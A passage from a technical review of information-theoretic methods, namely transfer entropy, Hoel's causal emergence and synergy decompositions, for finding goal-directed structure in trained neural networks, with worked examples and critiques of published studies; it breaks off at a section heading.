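They first removed gates one at a time to see which ones each brain needed, then used the gate table to estimate the error from the needed gates. In the motion detectors, transfer entropy would assign 3.31 bits correctly and 1.33 bits wrongly per brain. In the sound localisers, the figures were 3.95 and 2.39 bits.

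Then they recorded the neurons while the brains worked through every possible trial, computed the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons, and counted any value above zero as a connection. They compared the result with a map of real influences worked out from the wiring and logic.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections found | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Absent connections reported as present | 7.7% | 18.5% |
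| Correct arrows per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False arrows per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

The percentages make the graphs look more accurate than they are, because most pairs of neurons are not connected and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false arrows. Nearly three in four arrows were false in the motion detectors, and more than four in five in the sound localisers. Some false arrows pointed backwards, from effect to cause, like the one in the ring. A higher threshold removes real arrows as well as false ones.

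The missed connections came from gates that hide information, as expected from the table. The false ones came largely from accidental regularities in short recordings, with 64 snapshots per brain for motion detection and only 20 for sound localisation. Longer recordings would not have helped, because the brains are deterministic and would only have repeated themselves. Large networks with varied inputs don't have this limit. The test was easy in other ways, because the neurons were noiseless and all of them were recorded. Error rates also differed between the two tasks, so a rate measured on one network may not hold for another.

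### Uses on trained networks

None of the studies of trained networks described here tried to locate an agent or found one. Their results still show how much a transfer-entropy graph reveals about what a network's parts do.

The most direct evidence comes from Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*. They trained small recurrent networks, whose 16 hidden nodes feed back into themselves, to recognise eight kinds of block from a short sequence of images. Fifty networks learned by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting all the weights at once to reduce the error, and fifty by simulated evolution. Hintze and Adami replaced each continuous activation with 1 if it was above the node's median and 0 otherwise, which gives every node the most entropy that two values allow and keeps the transfer entropy finite.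 They compared the transfer entropy between nodes with how much performance fell when they added noise to the connecting weights.

They found no correlation between transfer entropy and importance for single pairs of nodes with either training method. They had suspected that groups of nodes carried the information, but transfer entropy from sets of up to 15 nodes to a single target did not correlate with importance either. The results for large sets are weak evidence, because 24 input sequences of four steps provide at most 96 network states, while 15 binary nodes have 32,768 possible patterns. The data were more adequate for single pairs, where high transfer entropy did not indicate that the network relied on a connection.

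Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, had more success with relay information, a related quantity that needs no time series. It is the part of the information shared by the correct label and the network's answer that passes through a chosen set of hidden nodes and not through the others. They measured it in a network with 20 hidden nodes that classified handwritten digits. Starting with all the nodes, they repeatedly removed the one that contributed least. This took about 30 seconds, while checking all of the roughly one million sets took about 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9 percent of the sets carried more information than the ones the quick method found.

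They also built a control network with known modules by joining ten tiny networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognise a different digit. The method identified the right pair of nodes for each digit. It found no such modules in a network trained normally on all ten digits. The information there was spread across the nodes, and many were dispensable because others carried the same information. Relay information explained at least 75 percent of the variation in the damage from deleting nodes in the control network, but as little as 45 percent in the normal network. If ordinary training spreads a goal-directed part across a network in the same way, there may be no compact cluster to find.

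In *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) used what they call transfer entropy to decide which attention layers to remove from an image classifier. They removed 5 of its 12 attention layers with no loss of accuracy. Removing 6 lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when they chose the layers at random.

They switched a layer off and measured how much the estimated entropy of the network's final output changed. This is an intervention, unlike Schreiber's transfer entropy, which is computed from observations of natural activity. The estimate adds up the logarithms of the output channels' standard deviations, so doubling every channel's values would raise it without adding any information. They also retrained the network while phasing layers out, which showed that the remaining layers could learn to take over. This is useful for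 saving memory but does not reveal what the removed layers were doing.

*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, describes networks that use transfer entropy between neurons to decide where to add feedback connections or to speed up training. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) computes transfer entropy between a classifier's layers, treating each training sweep as a time step, to look for signs of grokking, a sudden late improvement on new data. In that paper, transfer entropy measures how much changes in one layer during training help to predict later changes in another. It does not trace how the finished network handles an input.

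Measuring transfer entropy during training can also produce false positives. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) computed transfer entropy between the actions of learning agents that came from separate runs and had never interacted. The standard test, which compares the measured value with values from shuffled data, indicated an influence in 100 percent of these pairs in one game and 99.95 percent in another.

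The false alarms occurred because both series drifted over time, as each agent began by trying actions at random and did so less and less. Shuffling destroyed this drift along with any real link. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time, which preserves the drift, reduced the false alarms to 5.25 and 5.50 percent, close to the 5 percent that the test allows. In a version with four learners, the rate was still 9.8 percent. Drifting sequences of random bits also produced false alarms, so the effect doesn't require agents or learning. Two attention heads whose outputs drift with the position in a text could therefore falsely appear to inform each other.

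A directed graph of a network's parts can also be built without time series. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests whether later attention heads in the language model GPT-2 read what earlier heads write. It finds 1,051 links among 28,512 candidates, and the 144 heads fall into five communities. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the heads known to continue repeated sequences and two of the three known to copy the right name into a sentence. The communities therefore reflect real functions, but copying a name is very different from pursuing a goal.

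All the links in that graph run from an earlier layer to a later one, so no cluster in it can drive itself. This holds for standard text-generating transformers in general. Even at the next token, a head receives input only from lower layers, so its own output can affect it again only through the tokens the model generates. A search for a cluster that drives itself in such a model would have to include the generated text in the cluster.

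## Effective information and causal emergence in Hoel's sense

Transfer entropy is calculated from recordings of a system's activity, so it can miss influences that the recordings don't reveal. Effective information is measured by setting the system's state at random and observing the next state. It is the mutual information between those two states when all starting states are equally likely. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi used it to compare descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail. They found that a coarse description, which groups several states together, can score higher than the detailed one, and called this causal emergence. Searching for the highest-scoring description might therefore reveal the level at which an agent exists, without anyone choosing that level beforehand.

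### Determinism and degeneracy

Let X be the current state, Y the next state and n the number of states. With every value of X equally likely, effective information (EI) is

EI = I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the current one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, splits EI into three factors:

- determinism = 1 − H(Y | X) / log₂ n
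- degeneracy = 1 − H(Y) / log₂ n
- EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if every state leads to the same successor, and 0 if all next states are equally likely overall. Hoel defines effectiveness as determinism minus degeneracy. It reaches 1 only when each state has a single successor that it shares with no other state. A light switch that always works has an effectiveness of 1, and so does a dial whose 256 settings each give a bulb a different brightness. But the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8, because the dial has more states.

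### A chain with four states

In one four-state system, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If all four states are equally likely at the start, they are also equally likely one step later, so H(Y) is 2 bits and degeneracy is zero. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if the current state is 1, 2 or 3, and zero if it is 4. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

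We now merge states 1 to 3 into one state, A. Under Hoel's rule, setting the system to A means setting it to each of those three states equally often. A always leads to itself, as does state 4, so the merged system has 1 bit of EI. The causal emergence is the gain of 0.19 bits over the original system.

| Description | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 separate | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
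| 1 and 2 merged | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 merged with 4, 2 merged with 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Merging reduces the number of states, which lowers EI, but a good grouping raises effectiveness enough to more than compensate. A bad grouping, like the one in the last row, destroys nearly all the information. The gain can be much larger than 0.19 bits. If 999 states jump at random among themselves and one stays put, the detailed description has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while merging the 999 into one state gives a two-state description with an EI of 1 bit.

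In *now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel compares this to error correction, which lets a phone recover a clean signal from a noisy channel. A sender who used the four states as four symbols would often find the first three scrambled, but could avoid all misreadings by using only two symbols, "state 4" and "anything else".

Causal emergence does not require noise. Hoel also describes a fully deterministic network of six AND gates in which many states have the same successor. Its EI is 2.43 bits at the micro scale and 3 bits after the best grouping. Trained networks are usually deterministic too, so any causal emergence in them would have to come from states converging in this way.

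### Why it seemed relevant to agents

People describe agents coarsely. Someone who wants coffee will probably go to the kitchen whatever the exact state of each neuron, just as state A leads to A whichever of its three members the system is in. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel said that causal emergence is a way of claiming that the "agent description is really real". In a network that plays a game, many patterns of activation might correspond to "go left". A search for the grouping with the most EI could in principle recover this "go left" variable without labels.

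Such a search would find a level of description, not a location. A merged state such as "go left" could depend on every unit, like the variables that Yang and colleagues' network learned. Hoel's method can also merge units instead of states, which does give a location, but the best description may not take that form.

*Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) raises the philosophical question of whether the effect is truly causal or emergent. According to the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), Dewhurst holds that Hoel's coarse descriptions offer causal explanations but no new causal powers. This would matter little to a researcher looking for agents, who could still use a reliable explanation.

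### Where the extra information comes from

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more damaging objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. A detailed description contains everything in the coarse one, since anyone who knows the exact state can work out the merged state. He argues that the coarse description therefore doesn't carry more information about the future, and that the gain comes from normalisation.

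In the four-state chain, the coarse and detailed descriptions have the same effective information whenever their starting probabilities match. When the four detailed states are equally likely, state A should have a probability of three quarters, but the coarse calculation gives it one half. If A is given three quarters, both descriptions have 0.81 bits. If state 4 instead gets one half and the other three states get one sixth each, the detailed description has 1 bit, as the coarse one does when A gets one half.

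Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* (2021) that matching the probabilities is the wrong comparison. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter flips the switch up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's proposal, the experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that count as each. The strength of the switch's effect would then depend on facts about atoms that have nothing to do with the bulb. Hoel accepts a different criticism, that nobody has proved that EI is the best measure of causation, so a better measure might not show causal emergence.

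Aaronson is right about the arithmetic, and Hoel does not dispute it in his reply. Instead, he defends his choice of question. In the published reviews of a later critique by Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, one reviewer thought this choice legitimate but said that it limits the measure to the nature of a mechanism rather than the activity a system actually displays. For a trained network, then, a higher-scoring coarse description would be a short list of settings with reliable effects, and would contain no information about the network's behaviour that the activations lacked.

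### Sharing causation across scales

Hoel's later work tries to make causal emergence depend less on EI. In *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. They explain this by showing that the measures combine sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of e when c does not occur.

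*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) takes sufficiency and necessity as axioms, with determinism and degeneracy as their general forms. It removes the factor log₂ n from the earlier theory, so a description's score is its effectiveness. It also replaces the search for a single highest-scoring scale with a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one, and credits each step with the amount by which it raises the score.

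In the four-state chain, the detailed description contributes 0.41, merging states 1 and 2 adds 0.17, and merging in state 3 adds another 0.42. Hoel measures how evenly the gains are spread across the two merges by dividing each gain by their total and computing the entropy of the resulting shares, which he calls emergent complexity. In this chain it is 0.87 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two steps.

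The new score also detects cases of emergence that EI misses. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and the system always jumps to a random state in its current block. Merging each block into a single state raises effectiveness from 0.33 to 1 but leaves EI at 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the older theory.

Hoel presents the 2025 version as an answer to critics of the uniform distribution, because it can show gains even when the coarse probabilities match the detailed ones. It does so for the four-state chain. With matching probabilities, both descriptions have 0.81 bits, but effectiveness is 0.81 / 2 = 0.41 for the detailed description and 0.81 / 1 = 0.81 for the coarse one. The whole gain comes from dividing the same information by a smaller number. The version based on sufficiency and necessity has no such divisor, but it compares predictions of different precision. It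 is easier to be sure that the next state will be 1, 2 or 3 than that it will be 2. So the 2025 theory no longer needs mismatched probabilities to show gains, but Aaronson's basic point still holds.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method from one path to every possible grouping. Each grouping is credited only with its improvement over all the finer groupings beneath it. Four states allow 15 groupings, and four of these earn credit in the chain above: the three that merge two of states 1 to 3, and the one that merges all three. One of the paper's own examples has five states: a source, a two-state cycle and two end points. Only five of its 52 groupings add anything, and the division into source, cycle and end points adds the most.

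This picture suits agents better than one with a single best scale, since a network that plans might have meaningful structure at the level of circuits, sub-goals and whole plans. Jansma and Hoel can distinguish "top-heavy" systems, where the coarse scales contribute most, from "bottom-heavy" ones, and can design systems with exactly one emergent scale.

The drawback is that they require the probability of every transition, and the number of possible groupings grows extremely fast with the number of states. Three on-off units have eight states and allow 4,140 groupings, while four units have 16 states and allow more than 10 billion. Jansma and Hoel use a sampling method for larger systems, and Hoel describes a matrix method that estimates the gain without searching through the groupings, but both methods still start from the table of transition probabilities.

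### What it means to set a merged state

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to how the theory handles interventions on coarse variables such as total cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite associations with heart disease, so an intervention to raise the total is ambiguous because the result depends on which kind goes up. Hoel's rule removes the ambiguity by averaging over all the detailed ways to raise the total, but the equal weights in that average are arbitrary.

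One of the reviewers replied that opposite effects should cancel out and lower EI, so a search for the highest EI would tend to reject such a grouping. It does reject the worst cases, like the grouping in the last row of the table, but milder ambiguity can survive. Suppose state 1 has a 30 percent chance of escaping to state 4 and otherwise behaves as before. Merging states 1 to 3 into A still raises EI, from 0.69 to 0.76 bits. The coarse description now gives A a 10 percent chance of escaping, but the chance is actually 30 percent from state 1 and zero from the other two. If A were a network's supposed "planning" state, an experimenter who switched it on would get different results depending on which activations they used.

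Their second objection is that merging states and then skipping a step can give a different answer from skipping a step and then merging. In a system where state 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 stays put, states 1 and 2 can be merged into A. A has a 50 percent chance of remaining in A after one step, so the coarse description predicts a 25 percent chance after two. But states 1 and 2 both reach state 3 within two steps, so the true chance is zero. In a network, the coarse description could therefore depend on whether an analyst skipped layers before or after grouping the activations.

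Eberhardt and Lee trace both problems to the averaging and to the uniform distribution, which the analyst chooses rather than derives from the system. *Causal Emergence 2.0* partly deals with the second problem by checking every grouping against the detailed dynamics and discarding inconsistent ones. That should exclude the three-state example, where merging also lowers EI.

### Effective information in trained networks

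EI requires knowledge of a system's detailed dynamics, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* points out that observers of natural systems rarely have this knowledge. Trained networks are much better suited to EI because their weights are available and an experimenter can set their activations to any value.

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) set all the units in one layer to independent random values, sorted the activations into bins, and computed the mutual information between that layer and the next. They repeated this during training on two standard tasks. One network, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units, learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. The other, with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units, learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. To keep the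 calculation manageable, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 to 5 × 5 pixels and used only the digits 0 to 4. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and used 10 million random samples for each measurement.

EI changed most when the loss, the error that training reduces, was falling fastest, and stayed roughly flat once the networks had begun to overfit. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the networks learned by plain gradient descent, which changes the weights most where the loss is steepest. Almost any quantity that depends on the weights would tend to change most at the same time.

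Marrow and colleagues also split EI into two parts. Sensitivity is the sum of the information that each connection would transmit on its own, and degeneracy is the amount lost because connections overlap. For a single connection, sensitivity peaks at a moderate weight and then falls as the receiving unit saturates. The layers of the digit network moved further apart on these two dimensions than those of the iris network, and extra layers that the task did not need hardly moved. They suggest that layers take on distinct roles to match the complexity of the task. This remains a hypothesis, because they tested two tasks with three runs each, and the networks differed in size.

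The study measured EI at only one level of detail. It did not test for causal emergence by merging states or units and checking whether the coarser description had higher EI. It therefore does not show whether these networks have a preferred coarse scale, let alone an agent at that scale.

The method as it stands also would not work on a large model. The digit network has 216 weights, while language models have billions. In the convergence tests, which used 8 bins per unit, 10 million samples were enough for layers up to 6 units wide. Wider layers have too many joint states to sample adequately. At the same resolution, even the digit network's 25-unit input layer has about 4 × 10²². Adding up the information between pairs of units takes much less computation, and Marrow and colleagues did this for layers of 30 units, but it misses joint effects such as XOR.

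Later research has mostly taken other directions. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that emergence in a network's narrowest layer rises during training and correlates with performance on new data, but its synergy-based definition of emergence measures a different quantity from Hoel's. Other researchers, like Yang and colleagues, use neural networks to find coarse descriptions of other systems. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) describes one such framework, the Neural Information Squeezer, and warns that such methods rely heavily on sufficient data and a well-trained network.

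### Noise that a network never meets

Marrow and colleagues set units independently and at random, but a network's units are strongly correlated in normal operation, so most of the random patterns would never occur. Suppose units X and Y always have equal values in practice, and a third unit computes their XOR. The third unit is then always 0 and carries no information. Independent noise makes X and Y differ half the time, so the connection gets a full bit of EI because of a difference that never occurs in practice.

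Marrow and colleagues regard this independence from the data as a strength. How a network generalises depends on its response to inputs it has not yet seen, and a measure tied to one dataset cannot capture that. The argument is especially strong for agents, because a goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations might not show up in ordinary recordings.

Uniform noise is a poor way to find such a goal, however. If a mechanism switches on only when 20 particular on-off units are all on, random settings will trigger it about once in a million tries, and it will add only about 0.00002 bits to the EI. EI therefore counts some connections that never matter at full weight, but includes almost nothing from a rare trigger that might matter a great deal. Using interventions that resemble realistic inputs would help with the irrelevant connections, but the result would no longer be EI, which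 is defined by the uniform distribution.

### Does a preferred coarse scale suggest a goal?

The four-state chain shows causal emergence but pursues no goal, so the measure fails this non-agent control. Hoel's example of a coarse cause in *Causal Emergence 2.0* has the same problem. The temperature of a room explains a thermostat's reading better than the positions of all the air molecules do. A thermostat can regulate the room, but this explanation covers only its reading and would apply equally to a thermometer.

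Coarse descriptions can be better in ways that don't involve behaviour. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence as an improvement in any chosen property under an allowed, non-trivial simplification. By this definition, a static polygon shows emergence if reducing it from 81 corners to 9 makes it more symmetrical. They stress that whether something counts as emergent depends on the chosen property and simplification. A network could therefore have one preferred scale for EI and another for some other measure, with no special reason to treat either as the agent's scale.

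The best argument for linking causal emergence to goals is that goal-directed systems tend to reach the same outcome from many starting points, although a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl does so too. Hoel describes high degeneracy, where many states lead to the same few, as a mark of attractor dynamics. It is one of the conditions under which a coarse description can have higher EI than a detailed one. In Aaronson's example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. Merging the first seven states raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1 bit.

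The measure works even less well when control is perfect. If a controller brings a room to exactly 20 degrees in one step from any starting temperature, every state has the same successor, so EI is zero. Merging states can't raise it, because the merged states also all have the same successor.

An adjustable thermostat does better. Suppose the dial has two settings, the room has two possible temperatures, and the room always reaches the chosen temperature in one step. Merging the states that share a dial setting leaves EI at 1 bit but raises effectiveness from 0.5 to 1. The 2025 theory would therefore favour a description that keeps the dial setting, which is the thermostat's goal, and ignores the starting temperature. But if the room were replaced with a screen that displays the number on the dial, the table of transitions would be identical, and so would every score, even though the screen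 has no goal.

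## Synergy: when the whole predicts more than its parts

Hoel's theory compares descriptions of a whole system at different levels of detail, while a second theory, also called causal emergence, compares the whole with its separate parts. In the second theory, a property is emergent if it predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. This can be calculated from ordinary recordings, without setting the system's state at random as effective information requires. If a network pursued a goal through the joint activity of many units, this kind of measure might detect it where a unit-by-unit scan would fail.

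### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry information about a target, Y. In 2010 Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits this information into four amounts. Redundant information is available from either source alone. Each source may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, use the two eyes as an example. Either eye alone can see an object's colour, so that information is redundant, but the information about depth that we get by combining the two views is synergistic.

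The four amounts have to satisfy three equations:

- I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁
- I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

With four unknowns and three equations, someone has to define one of the amounts separately. The most common choice is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The less informative source then never has any unique information. For fair coins, the rule gives these values in bits:

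| Sources and target | Total | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ copies X₁, and Y = X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, Y = X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 (X₁ only) | 0 |
| Independent, Y = X₁ XOR X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent, Y = X₁ AND X₂ | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent, Y = the pair (X₁, X₂) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are what most people would expect, but the last one is odd. Its target is just a list of two unrelated coin flips, yet the rule assigns the coins 1 bit of shared information about it, and then another bit of synergy to make up the total.

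### Following the parts through time

*Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to systems that change over time, as integrated information decomposition, or ΦID. ΦID takes the mutual information between the joint state of two units now and their joint state at the next step, and splits it into 16 parts, one for each pairing of the four kinds of information in the present with the four in the future. In the Syn→Syn part, for example, only the two units together carry the information, both now and at the next step. The paper proposed this breakdown because earlier measures of a system's integration reduced all of it to one number, so quite different systems could get the same score.

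The oddity in the last row of the table gets worse here. Suppose two units never interact, and each starts at a random value, 0 or 1, and keeps it forever. Together they carry 2 bits from one step to the next. Applying the minimum rule throughout correctly gives 1 bit to each unit's unique memory of itself. But it also gives 1 bit each to Red→Syn and Syn→Red, −1 bit to each of four other parts, and 2 bits to Syn→Syn, which is persistent synergy, even though the units never interact.

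### The Ψ test and the parity of two bits

With more than a few units, the full decomposition takes too much computation. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, derived a cheaper test for someone who already has a candidate variable V, computed from the system's state:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

The sum runs over all the parts. If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the parts do when their separate predictions are added together, and V is emergent. This holds under any definition of redundancy that has a few basic properties.

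The simplest example has two bits. Their parity is even if they match and odd if they differ. At each step, the parity stays the same, and the next state is random between the two with that parity.

| State now | Parity | State next |
|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | even | 00 or 11, equally likely |
| 01 or 10 | odd | 01 or 10, equally likely |

If all four states are equally likely at the start, the current parity determines the next parity, so I(V now; V next) is 1 bit. Parity is the XOR of the two bits, so either bit alone gives no information about the next parity, and Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. If the system preserved its parity only nine times in ten, Ψ would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

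Even someone who knows the whole current state cannot predict either bit's next value. The parity persists although no single bit carries it or depends on it. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling and contrast it with downward causation, where a property of the whole predicts an individual part. Downward causation would occur if, for instance, the first bit took on the old parity at each step while the second was random.

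The result depends on what counts as a part. We can describe the same system by its parity and its first bit, which together determine the second bit. The parity is now one of the parts, and Ψ = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano and colleagues accept this and argue that a theory about parts and wholes should give a new answer when the parts change. That is reasonable for a flock, where the birds are the obvious parts, but this dependence is a bigger problem for a residual stream because the analyst chooses the axes.

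The parity system pursues no goal, yet it has the highest Ψ possible for a two-valued variable. Ψ is also positive for other non-agents. Rosas and colleagues simulated collisions in the Game of Life on a grid of 225 cells, defined V as the types of moving pattern present, and found a Ψ of 0.58. Ψ was also positive for the centre of a simulated flock of ten birds, as long as the birds avoided each other moderately. It was positive for a real agent too, a macaque reaching with its arm. In that case V was the monkey's wrist position as estimated from 64 electrodes on its brain, and Ψ was about 1.28 at the shortest delay.

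A positive Ψ doesn't require the parts to interact. For example, two quantities can drift independently, each keeping 90 percent of its deviation from the mean at every step and picking up enough Gaussian noise to keep its variance constant. If V is their average, it has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, which gives 1.20 bits. Each quantity has a correlation of 0.64 with the next average, which gives 0.37 bits, or 0.75 bits for both. Ψ is the difference, 0.45 bits. This is correct by the theory's definition, because the average predicts itself better than its parts do, but it means that averaging unrelated units can be enough to produce emergence.

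### A synergistic core in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues applied ΦID to language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and to DeepSeek V2 Lite. The models answered 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue about grief. The team used the lengths of the attention heads' outputs over 100 tokens, as described earlier. For DeepSeek, they instead used the output lengths of its "experts", which are blocks of units that each process only some of the tokens.

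They then computed Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of heads and averaged each head's values over all its pairs. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in all the model families, and in Pythia-1B it emerged only during training. Ranks are relative, though, so some heads will rank highest for synergy even in a network with very little of it.

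The team also tested whether the models depend on the synergistic heads. Deleting heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than deleting them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to redundant heads lowered accuracy the least.

In the last experiment, they trained a small mathematics model further while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half worked best. Its reported advantage in Hedges' g (the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples) was about 1.4 over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. A g of 5.0 means the two groups of five runs barely overlapped, but the gap in accuracy could still be modest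 if the runs within each group were very similar. With supervised training, where the model imitates worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that the score picks out heads that matter for mathematics, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the randomly chosen heads came from the whole model, so the experiments may partly have measured the importance of the middle layers. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads at the same depth would distinguish the two explanations.

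The example of the two unconnected units suggests another explanation for the core. If the outputs of middle-layer heads change slowly and independently of one another, the minimum rule will assign them persistent synergy even if they combine no information. One could test this by pairing a head's record from one prompt with another head's record from a different prompt, since any synergy remaining in such pairs could not come from the heads working together.

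Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones and synergistic heads with random ones, but they did not score a non-agent control. Their comparisons show what training adds, but not whether the result is related to goals. A network trained only to label images might also have a synergistic core. When the team treated the pairwise scores as a network of links, the redundant links formed separate modules, while the synergistic ones connected heads more efficiently across the whole model, so the core does not look like a compact part either.

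### Emergence and reward in trained policies

Reinforcement-learning policies are a more natural place to look for goals, because training rewards them for results. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained policies on six tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. For each task, they used networks with and without memory and two training algorithms, with ten runs of every combination. They tested each run at 21 points during training, with ten episodes each time, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

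In every episode, the researchers recorded the activity of a 64-unit layer that feeds the choice of action. They divided the units into two groups with a spectral cut, averaged the activity in each group and applied ΦID to the two averages under a Gaussian assumption. The emergence score was the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling. It described the layer as a whole, so it could not show that some subset of units was pursuing the goal.

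Pigozzi and Levin first asked whether emergence changed in the direction associated with higher reward. They summarised each emergence curve with a few statistics, such as its trend and number of peaks, and reduced these to two dimensions. They then compared the direction of overall change in this space with the direction that best predicted reward, scoring the match from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

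| Task | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

The negative score is for Crafter, the task that needs the most long-term planning, so emergence moved the wrong way in the task where agent-like structure would be most expected. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that early exploration may explain this. Extreme scores are also less surprising than they look, because two random directions in two dimensions score above 0.86 or below −0.86 about a third of the time. The scores were significantly higher than those of random projections, but not significantly different from those of ordinary statistics such as entropy, autocorrelation and activation size. Over single steps, alignment was close to zero in all six tasks.

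They then tried to predict each run's final reward from the first fifth of its training. In all six tasks, emergence predicted it better than any single ordinary statistic. Compared with all of them combined, emergence did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding emergence to the combined set improved the prediction in three tasks and made no difference in the other three. So the score contains some information about learning that the ordinary statistics lack, at least in half of the tasks.

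Pigozzi and Levin interpret the score as a measure of "selfhood" and suggest that successful policies establish selves. The experiments do not test this, because they too lack a non-agent control. Every network they scored was a policy in training. A useful comparison would be a network of the same size trained to predict the next observation in the same episodes, without choosing actions. If its emergence also rose as it learned, the measure would be tracking learning in general. Pigozzi and Levin say they can't yet tell whether emergence helps policies learn or only accompanies learning.

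### Learning the emergent variable

Computing Ψ requires a candidate for V, which someone searching for an unknown agent doesn't have. In *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find one. The network computes V from the system's state, and training adjusts its weights to maximize Ψ. Other networks estimate the mutual information terms.

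They tested it on strings of random bits with two regularities. The last bit kept its value 99 percent of the time, and so did the parity of all the others. The method found the parity, with a Ψ close to the true value of 0.92 bits. When they trained it only to make V predict itself, it found the last bit instead. A standard recurrent network trained to predict the next string also learned the last bit but almost nothing about the parity, so its hidden state showed no emergence.

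To find a second variable, they penalised anything that shared information with the first. The method then returned the XOR of the parity and the last bit, an emergent variable they had not deliberately included. In the Game of Life, the method learned a variable that let them identify, with 53 percent accuracy, which of four shapes a glider currently had. They could not recover the glider's position from it at all.

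This removes the need to guess V, but the method favours variables that are spread over many units. The only regularity the recurrent network learned well was the one carried by a single bit. If trained policies also store goals in this simple form, a search that maximises Ψ will miss them. Training can also be unstable, because the network that computes V can raise its score by exploiting errors in the estimates instead of finding real synergy.

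### The case for decomposition

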